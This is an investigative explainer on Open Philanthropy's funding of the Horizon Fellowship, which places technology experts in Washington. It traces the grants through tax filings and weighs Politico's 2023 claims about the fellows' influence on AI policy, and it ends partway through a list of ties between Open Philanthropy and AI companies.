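# Open Philanthropy's Funding of the Horizon Fellowship

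## How the fellowship began and how it works

The Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington, DC, and pays them while they work there. The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), a nonprofit that Remco Zwetsloot and Joan Gass founded in 2022, runs the programme. The fellowship started in 2021 under another name, as a project of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

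Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives away money that comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It sorted most of its work under two headings, global health and wellbeing and "global catastrophic risks", the second of which covers pandemics and advanced AI. It took an interest in AI several years before the fellowship began, and in 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. By 2021 it had concluded that US government policy would shape how AI and biotechnology developed, and that too few people who understood these fields worked on that policy.

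### The 2021 call

The idea for a fellowship came from Zwetsloot, who told the story in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). After a doctorate in political science and a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, he joined the team that launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He helped with its hiring in 2019 and kept meeting applicants who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire a policy person and teach them the basics of AI. He knew of very few programmes he could send the technical applicants to. Open Philanthropy was the think tank's main funder, so he already knew people there. He had no nonprofit and had never run one, and Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project on a trial basis.

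Open Philanthropy invited applications to its Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021, with a deadline of 15 September. The call named three existing fellowships as models. The oldest large one is run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which sent seven fellows to Capitol Hill in 1973 and now places more than 250 a year across the federal government, according to the association's *AAAS STPF*. TechCongress is younger and works only with Congress. Its founder, Moore (2021), described it in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* as a way to place computer scientists and engineers with members of Congress as technology advisers. The Scoville Fellowship places junior people in think tanks.

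These programmes gave Open Philanthropy some reason to expect that offices would take its fellows. TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020, and 100 congressional offices had shown interest in 30 AAAS fellows in 2019. Open Philanthropy changed the scope by covering Congress, the executive branch and think tanks in one programme and restricting the subject to the technologies it worried about.

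### From application to placement

Applicants chose among three tracks. Fellows in the executive branch would do research, write policy documents and brief officials. Congressional fellows would work for a member or a committee, and their likely tasks included drafting legislation and preparing hearings. Think tank fellows would do research and publish it. Only the think tank track had a junior level, for people who had just finished a bachelor's or master's degree; everyone else needed several years of experience. Open Philanthropy expected most fellows to be new to policy work.

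Applicants first submitted a CV, a personal statement, short essays and, for think tank placements, a writing sample. Outside advisers helped Open Philanthropy review the applications. Think tank and executive branch finalists then took an eight-week, part-time course from home, which required about seven hours a week and included a weekend in Washington at or near the end. They could keep their jobs during the course. Congressional finalists moved to Washington for three weeks of full-time training with a partner organisation not named in the call for applications, and were paid from the first day.

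Finalists then had to match with a congressional office, agency or think tank that would host them. Open Philanthropy's staff introduced them to hiring managers, coached them for interviews and commented on their writing samples, but the host decided whom to accept. Finalists had two months to secure a place, or three weeks on the congressional track, and anyone who didn't find one left the programme.

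A placement lasted six months for junior fellows and twelve for the rest. Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host office could agree to extend it for a second term of the same length. Open Philanthropy paid the fellows, so the host office did not have to. It paid some directly, through what it called a scholarship grant, and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mostly on what the host required.

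### The first fifteen fellows

Fifteen people completed this process and took up placements in 2022, at a cost of about $2.9 million. Open Philanthropy published their names, tracks and hosts.

Two fellows went to Congress, both to the Senate. Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, where his work included supporting the Senate AI Caucus. Julia Pan joined the Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science. Three went to executive agencies. Lisa Einstein joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Jess Rogers joined the policy office of the Department of Defense, and Katarina Watney joined a unit of the Department of Health and Human Services that coordinates emergency response.

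The other ten worked outside government. The Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took two each. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Democracy and Technology took one each.

Ten of the fifteen fellows in the first cohort worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Rogers and Watney were both biosecurity fellows, so only three of the cohort worked on AI inside the federal government. That is too few to support any large claim about the programme's early influence, although think tank fellows can also reach officials, and placements in senators' offices in 2023 raised that number.

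### From Open Philanthropy to Horizon

Open Philanthropy (2022) announced a second call on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. The design had barely changed. Training now took ten weeks, and one of the main selection criteria was alignment with Open Philanthropy's priorities. Open Philanthropy hoped that some fellows would stay in policy. Others might find that government did not suit them and move to AI governance work at technology companies or effective altruist organisations, which Open Philanthropy also counted as a good result because they would take with them a better understanding of how Washington works.

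By the time this second cohort trained in early 2023, Horizon, a separate nonprofit, had taken over the programme. Zwetsloot said he had always planned to set up such a nonprofit, with Open Philanthropy as one of several funders, and that one full cycle had shown enough demand to go ahead. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon launch grants and stopped running the fellowship itself. Horizon counts its fellows from 2022, so its totals include the fifteen whom Open Philanthropy selected and paid for.

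It is harder to establish how separate the two were before the handover. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he "ran the project independently" and that the relationship was hands-off from the beginning. That may well describe the daily work, but formally, people applied to Open Philanthropy under criteria that it published in its own name, and a fellow who wanted a second term needed its consent.

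### Size and pay today

The programme has more than doubled its yearly intake. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 in training for 2026, its largest cohort so far. The advertisement elsewhere gives the total as "100+", which fits only if it includes the 35. TechCongress placed 14 fellows in 2025 and hoped for 20 in 2026, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. All of those fellows go to Congress, while most of Horizon's first cohort did not.

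Pay has also risen. The 2023 figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the page for the second call. The 2026 figures come from Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and the 2027 figures come from Horizon's latest call, which Binghamton University reposted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

| Cohort | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow | Health or benefits stipend |
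|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | none | $15,000 |
| 2026 | $75,000 | $113,000 | none | $15,000 |
| 2027 | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more | $17,000 |

The senior level is new for 2027 and is meant for people with about twelve or more years of experience, who would advise senior decision-makers or lead a line of work. All fellows can also claim up to $3,000 for moving to Washington and receive $3,000 for professional development.

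Horizon's results look very good, but they are self-reported. It put its placement rate at 100% in the 2026 call and at "nearly 100%" in the call for 2027, so at least one person has presumably gone without a match. It also reports that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. The 2026 call put the alumni figure at 100%, but that included people who had gone to graduate school. The closest thing to an outside check is *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment by Founders Pledge, a group that advises donors. Its staff interviewed several current and former fellows, who all said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors but conceded that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. None of these accounts compares the fellows with similar applicants whom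 Horizon turned down, and people who apply for a policy fellowship are more likely than most to end up in policy anyway.

Horizon has added other programmes alongside the fellowship. The Career Accelerator, which began in 2025, is a part-time remote course for people who want to move into AI policy, with grants of up to $100,000 per participant. Its first two cohorts together had more than 60 participants and received about $400,000 in grants, and Horizon planned to raise the total to at least $1 million a year. In the summer of 2026 Horizon also recruited for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices to work on AI security as quickly as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) gives the pay as $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. In 2023 Zwetsloot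 had warned against paying so much that the fellowship attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. The new programme seeks people who can be useful from the first day, and its pay suggests that Horizon now gives speed more weight, at least in this programme.

### Why an outside body may pay people who work in government

In Politico on 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon traced the fellowship's arrangement with both Congress and the agencies to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Act is at least part of the explanation for the agencies. It allows temporary exchanges of staff between the federal government and states, universities, tribal governments and "other eligible organizations", according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024). A nonprofit would have to qualify under the last category. Agencies can also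 use a hiring authority called Schedule A(r) for fellowship programmes, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resouces for Federal Managers* (2023) gives the AAAS fellowships as its example.

Congress has its own rules on fellows, in the House manual and the Senate's standing rules, which do not rest on the 1970 Act. House members may not supplement their official budgets with private money, and since 1977 the ban has also covered free labour, because a donated worker is worth as much to an office as a donated salary. The House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for internships, fellowships and similar programmes if the programme primarily educates the participant and does not give special interests an undue advantage. An office should therefore not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization",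 apart from what the fellow learns. In the manual's example, a pharmaceutical company goes on paying one of its scientists while she works for the Science Committee. The committee may accept her if she stays away from legislation that would directly benefit the company.

A Horizon fellow does not quite match the manual's definition of a fellow, someone in mid-career who still draws their usual salary from an employer. But the manual also permits visiting fellows who live on a stipend from an educational programme, which is much closer to Horizon's arrangement.

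Both congressional fellows of 2022 worked in the Senate, where the main safeguard is disclosure. Under Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, an office may use an outsider full-time for more than 90 days in a year only if that person agrees in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct (government employees are exempt). The supervisor must also report who pays the person, and how much, when the work starts, every quarter and when it ends. These reports are public, according to the form used to file them, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025).

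The Senate also limits the work fellows can do. *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, quotes a Senate rule that bars fellows from working on issues tied to the interest of the "company or industry" that funds them. That wording easily covers a drug maker or a chip company, but it is less clear how it applies to a foundation that sells nothing and holds strong views on how Congress should treat a technology.

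The House had no equivalent of the Senate's reports when the Project on Government Oversight compared the two chambers. House fellows and their host offices did not have to disclose who paid the fellows, and the group argued that the House could not enforce its limits on fellows' work without that information.

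## What grant records and tax filings show

Public records show that Open Philanthropy and bodies linked to it made $14,807,930 in grants for the fellowship and for Horizon, all from 2022. Nearly all the money came from Good Ventures, the private foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, which pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The rest came from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a separate legal entity that can also fund advocacy.

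| Date | Payer | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Good Ventures | Technology Policy Fellowship, 2022 cohort | $2,869,940 |
| Second half of 2022 | Good Ventures | General support for Horizon | $11,837,990 |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy Action Fund | Project support for Horizon | $100,000 |
| | | **Total** | **$14,807,930** |

In October 2023, Politico reported only the funding for the first cohort, nearly $3 million, because it could not obtain a later total. On 15 May 2024, seven months after the article, Good Ventures signed the tax return that discloses the largest grant.

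### The money for the first cohort

Open Philanthropy describes the January 2022 award as money for the fellows, some of their hosts and other programme costs. None of it went to Horizon as an institution. Good Ventures lists the same sum on its website. The award averages about $191,000 in costs per fellow across 15 fellows, most of whom were paid well below that amount.

A US private foundation must list every grant it pays on a yearly return called Form 990-PF, so part of this money can be traced to individual people. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023 lists payments totalling $927,083 to 11 of the 15 fellows. The payments range from $39,525 to $118,265, and all are labelled "research scholarship". The 11 include both fellows who went to the Senate, Julia Pan ($85,538) and Max Katz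 ($59,025). The foundation of two private donors was therefore paying them directly rather than through a think tank or partner organisation. Good Ventures answered no to a question on the form about whether it had agreed to pay a government official, presumably because a fellow on outside pay does not hold a government post.

Of the other four fellows, three went to executive agencies and one, Michael Yang, went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, which received $27,472 for a "fellowship related to AI risks". The three agency fellows may have drawn their pay through the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington nonprofit to which Good Ventures made four fellowship payments that year, worth $539,363. Two of those payments were for work on AI and biosecurity, but the return does not list the people they supported.

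Six of the think tanks and research centres that hosted fellows, including Yang's, received a total of $266,961 in payments whose descriptions fit the programme. Together with the payments to fellows, that makes about $1.19 million, or 42% of the award. Much of the remainder was probably paid in the previous tax year, which ended in June 2022, or through intermediaries. The 42% may also be too high, because some of the payments counted here may have covered second terms.

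Good Ventures also paid Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, a $35,000 "research scholarship" in the same tax year. The payment went to him personally, shortly before or after the foundation financed his nonprofit. The total above excludes it because nothing in the entry connects it to the fellowship.

### Horizon's launch grants

Good Ventures Foundation's tax return lists the $11,837,990 grant as a single payment to Horizon for "general support", which means Horizon could spend it on any part of its work. The grant made up 3.7% of the $320.9 million that Good Ventures paid in grants that year. Moskovitz supplied almost all of the new money Good Ventures took in.

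Good Ventures' tax year started on 1 July 2022. By 31 December, Horizon held $11.8 million in cash and was owed only $195, so the money must have arrived in the second half of 2022. The Good Ventures return separately lists grants approved but not yet paid. Horizon is not on that list, so Good Ventures had no outstanding commitment to Horizon at the end of June 2023.

The return does not list who recommended the grant, but it must be one of the launch grants from Open Philanthropy that Zwetsloot mentioned to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Horizon had no other income in 2022 large enough to fit the description.

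The smaller grant, of $100,000, came from the Action Fund, which Good Ventures' return lists as an affiliate under "common control". The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation, so it may lobby far more freely than a charity, but it also gives to ordinary charities. Intellispect's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* puts its 2022 spending at $55.3 million, so the Horizon grant was a very small part of its work. Horizon reported no lobbying that year.

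### Checking the sums against Horizon's own return

Horizon files a different form, the 990, which can be used to check these figures. A charity must name its large donors to the tax authority, but the public copy omits their names. According to the copy of its 2022 return on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit filings, Horizon reported revenue of $11,937,990, all of it contributions. That is exactly the sum of the Good Ventures and Action Fund grants.

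A schedule attached to the return makes a coincidence very unlikely. Schedule A measures how much of a charity's support comes from the general public. It counts each donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support and treats anything above that as an excess (gifts from governments and publicly supported charities count in full). The numbers work out as follows:

- Two per cent of $11,937,990 is $238,760.
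- Horizon reported an excess of $11,599,230.
- If one donor produced the whole excess, that donor gave $11,599,230 + $238,760 = $11,837,990, which is the Good Ventures grant to the dollar.
- If two donors had exceeded the limit, they would have given at least $11,599,230 + 2 × $238,760 = $12,076,750 between them, which is more than Horizon received.

A single donor therefore gave $11,837,990, and all other donors gave only $100,000. Schedule A cannot show who gave the $100,000, but Grantable, a database built from tax filings, lists one grant of exactly that size from the Action Fund in 2022, so Horizon's first-year money came wholly from these two sources. This also confirms that the $2.87 million for the first cohort never passed through Horizon's accounts.

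Only 2.8% of Horizon's support in 2022 counted as public. A charity of its type normally needs about a third, or it risks being reclassified as a private foundation. New organisations have five years before the test applies. Horizon therefore had both a legal and a practical reason to look for other donors. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the launch grants gave Horizon "some runway" and that it now had to raise money from a wide range of sources.

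### What Horizon did with the money

Horizon spent very little in 2022. It paid its two employees, Zwetsloot and Joan Gass, $33,750 each, and mainly worked on selecting the next cohort. The figures below come from its tax returns, as Siviq reports them. Siviq lists no return for 2025.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | $11,715,985 |
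| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | $11,876,590 |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | $19,945,170 |

An editor's note in The Chronicle of Philanthropy gives another figure, $2.66 million for Horizon's first year as an independent nonprofit. This matches the figure for neither 2022 nor 2023 and probably covers a twelve-month period spanning both years.

Horizon spent $9.68 million over the three years. The 2022 grants alone would have covered all of it and left about $2.3 million, so Horizon could have run its first two cohorts as an independent body without finding another donor. I don't think this means that Open Philanthropy paid for the whole programme through 2024, since Horizon raised $17.4 million in the two later years and nobody can say which dollar paid for which fellow. The 2022 grants made up about 41% of everything Horizon took in over the three years.

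Horizon ended 2024 with nearly four times that year's spending in reserve, so a shortage of money was not limiting it at that point. Founders Pledge argues that extra donations would let Horizon expand its fellowship and career resources. That may be right for a growing programme, since the 35 fellows in training for 2026 would cost about $6.7 million at the 2022 cost per fellow.

Some of the spending went to other fellowship programmes. In 2023 Horizon gave $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to Cause IQ, another database of nonprofit filings. Four smaller grants brought the year's total to about $1.09 million, roughly a quarter of Horizon's expenses. In 2024 it made only two grants, worth $147,000, according to Grantable.

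The grants to the Federation of American Scientists and TechCongress are described as "fellowship grant". They may have paid for Horizon's own fellows, whom a partner employed on its behalf, or for fellows the partner chose. The first seems more likely for the Federation of American Scientists, because Good Ventures had made similar payments to it before Horizon took over. Either way, counting only Open Philanthropy's direct grants to these organisations would leave out the money they received through Horizon.

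### The board

Horizon's board had three voting members in 2022: Zwetsloot, Gass and Helen Toner, who was its unpaid secretary and worked about an hour a week. At the time, Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board. The tax return lists one of the three as independent, which must be Toner, since the other two were Horizon's paid executives.

On this form, "independent" refers only to pay and business dealings with the charity itself, so a board member can qualify while working for another organisation that depends on the same donor. Toner worked for one such organisation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Good Ventures paid Georgetown University $17.89 million for the center in the same tax year that it made the Horizon grant. The payment is not evidence that Open Philanthropy directed Horizon's decisions, but all of Horizon's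 board members in its first year came from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded.

The board later grew. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer in Donald Trump's first administration, as a member. By 2024 the officers and directors included four unpaid people besides the founders: Josh Wentzel, Nick Allardice, Caroline Mehl and Andrew Weber.

### Donors whom the records do not name

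Horizon's funding is much harder to trace after 2022. Grantable lists no further grant from Good Ventures or the Action Fund through 2024, though filings reach such databases late. The two largest grants it dates to 2024 are $7,527,232 from National Philanthropic Trust and $3,398,603 from Vanguard Charitable. If Horizon received both that year, they made up about 83% of its 2024 revenue.

Both organisations sponsor donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to the sponsor, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The sponsor legally owns the money and makes the grant, so its tax return lists the grant as its own. The public can see that National Philanthropic Trust paid Horizon $7.5 million, but not which donor or donors the money came from.

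The donors could have no connection to Open Philanthropy, which would mean that Horizon had largely succeeded in broadening its support. They could also include Moskovitz and Tuna, or others who follow Open Philanthropy's advice. Good Ventures stated in its return that it had made no payments to donor-advised funds that it or its insiders controlled. That statement covers only the year to June 2023 and does not cover the couple's personal giving, so the 41% share is a minimum.

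Horizon has named some of its other supporters. The editor's note in The Chronicle of Philanthropy mentions the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Grantable lists $25,000 from the Amado foundation over two years. It lists nothing under the Lonsdale name, which is to be expected if that fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. Zwetsloot also said that Horizon turns down donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Outsiders cannot check how Horizon applies that rule to donors they cannot identify.

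Grantable and Cause IQ both list a grant of $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, another sponsor of donor-advised funds. Grantable dates it to 2022, but Horizon's revenue that year leaves no room for it. The grant does not fit in 2023 either, when contributions were only $3,930,916. An error in the year would not be surprising, since Grantable dates the Good Ventures grant to 2023 although Horizon had the cash by the end of 2022.

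Moving the grant to 2024 does not solve the problem either. The grants that Grantable lists for 2022 to 2024 total about $30.1 million, while Horizon's revenue for those years, including investment income, was $29.4 million. At least one entry must be wrong or belong to a different period. The $6.45 million remains unreconciled, and the totals here exclude it.

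## What Politico reported in October 2023

Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, on 13 October 2023. Its account of where the fellows worked and who paid them holds up well, and later tax filings showed far more money than Bordelon could report. His evidence that fellows shaped legislation is much weaker.

A month earlier, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had opened the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where senators heard from technology executives and other experts. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had just published a licensing framework that would require companies to get the government's permission to develop the most advanced AI systems.

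### Where the fellows worked

Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, and he used documents, interviews and web pages to establish where they worked. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators Schumer relied on to lead on AI legislation with him, each had a fellow who worked on AI or a closely related issue. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI.

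Politico also reported that fellows worked with the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Others worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the government.

This is the best-supported part of the article, because Horizon publishes the names and hosts of its fellows. The list seems to combine two cohorts. Heinrich's office, the Senate Commerce Committee, the Defense Department and an agency within Homeland Security had taken fellows in 2022. The offices of Rounds, Young and Blumenthal, the House Science Committee and the State Department were new hosts.

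The agency placements are harder to check without relying on Horizon. Agencies don't have to report staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to the government's central personnel office, as Senator Ted Cruz complained in a letter to the National Science Foundation that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Reporters therefore have no central list to compare with Horizon's.

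### The money he could and could not see

Bordelon put the funding for the first cohort at nearly $3 million, which is consistent with the $2.87 million grant that Open Philanthropy published. Open Philanthropy declined to give him an updated total, and Horizon declined to say what share of its money came from Open Philanthropy.

The grants known today total $14.8 million, about five times the sum in the article, and all date from 2022. Both organisations therefore knew of a much larger figure when he asked.

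A month before publication, the reporter could in principle have learned from Horizon's first tax return that it took in $11.9 million in 2022, nearly all of it from one unnamed donor. Horizon's managing director signed the return on 12 September 2023, according to Siviq, and Cause IQ shows that the IRS received it the same day. US charities must give a copy of their return to anyone who asks.

No public filing identified the donor until Good Ventures' return of May 2024, and Cause IQ added the grant to its database that August.

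The filings support Bordelon's main claim about funding better than his own evidence did. The 2022 grants could have paid for everything Horizon did through 2023, so it was fair to describe Horizon's fellows in October 2023 as funded by Open Philanthropy, even though Horizon was by then a separate organisation with some other income.

The Washington Examiner's later article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* includes the larger figure but contains two errors. It calls the first $2.9 million Horizon's seed funding, although none of it went to Horizon, and dates the $11.8 million to 2023 instead of 2022.

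### The think tanks and the licensing email

Bordelon presented the fellowship as part of a wider network and listed Open Philanthropy's grants to the think tanks RAND, CSET and the Center for a New American Security.

CSET depended on this money the most. Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

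RAND is much older and has many other funders, but the gifts to it were unusually flexible. In April 2023 it received $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who had earlier founded CSET. He used it for a research fund and a technology policy training programme, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million on the same terms in October 2023, the month of the article, partly for the same training programme and partly for a new centre for research on China. It gave a further $14 million for biosecurity, also at Matheny's discretion, and expected part of it to help bring new people into the field. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for at least two training routes into technology policy, one at Horizon and one at RAND.

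Matheny also had a direct tie to Horizon. The Washington Examiner reported that he once sat on its advisory board. In a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz described him as a member of Horizon's board. The advisory role is more likely, since Horizon's tax returns for 2022 and 2024 do not list him as a director.

Bordelon's most concrete evidence of policy advocacy was an email in which Jeff Alstott, who worked at RAND, sent congressional staff a proposal for AI licensing. Alstott was not a Horizon fellow, and Bordelon did not present him as one. He is part of the story because of RAND's funding and his personal ties to effective altruism. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* lists both him and Matheny among the people at RAND with strong connections to the movement.

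The email shows that a researcher at a think tank that received Open Philanthropy money promoted licensing to the people who write bills. Think tanks routinely do this, and the email doesn't show whether anyone in Congress used the proposal. Licensing also had more prominent advocates, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He called for it in May 2023 before the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired, four months before Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework.

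### Bordelon's later articles

Bordelon wrote about the subject several more times over the next seven months, and some of these articles have better evidence of influence than the first.

- *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants like Google and Microsoft* (3 December 2023) covered a separate group of congressional fellows, whom technology companies supported through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.
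- *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* (16 December 2023) described RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI.
- *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (26 December 2023) reported lawmakers' objections to a plan by the National Institute of Standards and Technology to fund AI research at RAND.
- *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington* (30 December 2023) was about the culture clash between effective altruists and the people who already worked on technology policy in the capital.
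- *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (23 February 2024) followed groups worried about catastrophic risk as they moved into open lobbying.
- *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) turned to the other side, a loose campaign against strict AI rules led by IBM and Meta. Its other backers included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch.

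The article on the executive order comes closest to showing that someone in the network changed an official text. According to Cruz's letter to RAND, Politico found that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked mainly on Section 4, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller contribution, initial recommendations for some provisions. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny had told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses "informed" both new export controls and the coming order.

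Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Together, the drafts from RAND and the match on all six points make a strong case that RAND influenced the order, although Cruz opposed the order and wanted to show that outsiders had written it, and people who followed the same debate would naturally share some ideas. Cruz noted that Horizon placed people at RAND, but he did not name any Horizon fellow as a drafter.

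Similarly, while Matheny worked in the Biden White House, he brought in CSET's Benjamin Buchanan, who became a leading figure in the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner found that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan and that the government reimbursed it. Buchanan said that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. In both cases, the influence came from established experts whose institutions had Open Philanthropy money and did not depend on the fellowship.

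### Whether fellows shaped legislation

Bordelon's article does not identify any bill, amendment or passage that a Horizon fellow wrote. The closest wording, "drafting legislation", comes from a general list of likely tasks in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for applications, which it wrote before selecting any fellows. Congressional staff ordinarily draft legislation, so some fellows probably did too, but the list doesn't show which fellows did or what they drafted.

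Photographs show two fellows at one of the AI Insight Forums. This is good evidence that they had access, since the meetings were closed and most people who wanted to influence AI policy could not get in. But staff often accompany the senators they work for, and the photographs do not show whether a fellow briefed the senator beforehand or influenced what the senator did afterwards.

The host offices are the best sources on what their fellows did. Bordelon asked the offices of Heinrich, Young and Blumenthal and both committees about their fellows' roles, and each either described the role or declined to. These responses don't settle much. Declining is not an admission, and an office that answers has good reason to make the role sound modest, because congressional ethics rules restrict what fellows may do on matters that concern their funders.

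Bordelon's article showed that the fellows were in a position to influence AI policy, but some readers took it to prove more. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy".

If an office with a fellow later backs strict AI rules, the fellow may not be the reason. Hosts choose their fellows, and a senator who already cares about AI is more likely to want one. Heinrich helped found the Senate AI Caucus in 2019, two years before Open Philanthropy announced its fellowship. To separate the fellow's effect from the senator's own views, a reporter would need drafts, internal emails or a colleague willing to say who wrote what.

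The Washington Examiner ran into the same difficulty two years later. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. The newspaper asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and it did not respond.

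The timing is suggestive, though many national security conservatives want tight chip controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Horizon told Politico that the host alone decides what a fellow works on. A person close to Horizon added that fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

Horizon's own publicity gives somewhat better evidence of what fellows do. In one profile, Horizon credits a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls". Another profile describes a fellow who studied whether those controls could reduce risks from the combination of AI and biology while working at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both fellows then received offers to stay in government. The profiles confirm that fellows do substantive work on policies their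 funder cares about. But they are meant to attract applicants, so they probably present that work generously, and neither credits a fellow with changing a particular rule or bill.

The headline's "took over Washington" therefore goes well beyond the article's evidence. In October 2023 Horizon had fellows in the offices of four of the 100 senators. But those four were Schumer's three partners on AI and the co-author of the main licensing proposal. A programme barely two years old, with most of its money from one funder, had placed staff in nearly every Senate office that led on the subject. That access was unusual enough to justify the story, even without proof that a fellow had changed a bill.

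Licensing was losing ground in Congress by the spring of 2024, which suggests that the network did not control the debate. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House's AI task force, as calling licences for the most advanced AI "the wrong path". He also said that more of his colleagues now doubted the need for them. Young, one of the senators who had hosted a fellow, told Bordelon that the steps the government had already taken were "by-and-large appropriate".

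## The charges, the replies and the later reaction

Most critics Bordelon quoted in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* objected to the arrangement itself, whether or not a fellow had changed a bill. Some saw a conflict of interest or a hidden funder. Others worried that the network would distract Congress from the harm AI was already doing. Bordelon also questioned how the programme chose its fellows.

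### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton, who directed congressional oversight work at the Project on Government Oversight, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Nor should they draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where the funder might gain. Bordelon thought this applied to Horizon because of Open Philanthropy's links to two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2023 the main links were these:

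- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in 2016 in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz founded and ran. The two companies also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.
- Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who later became Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025).
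- Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four board members.
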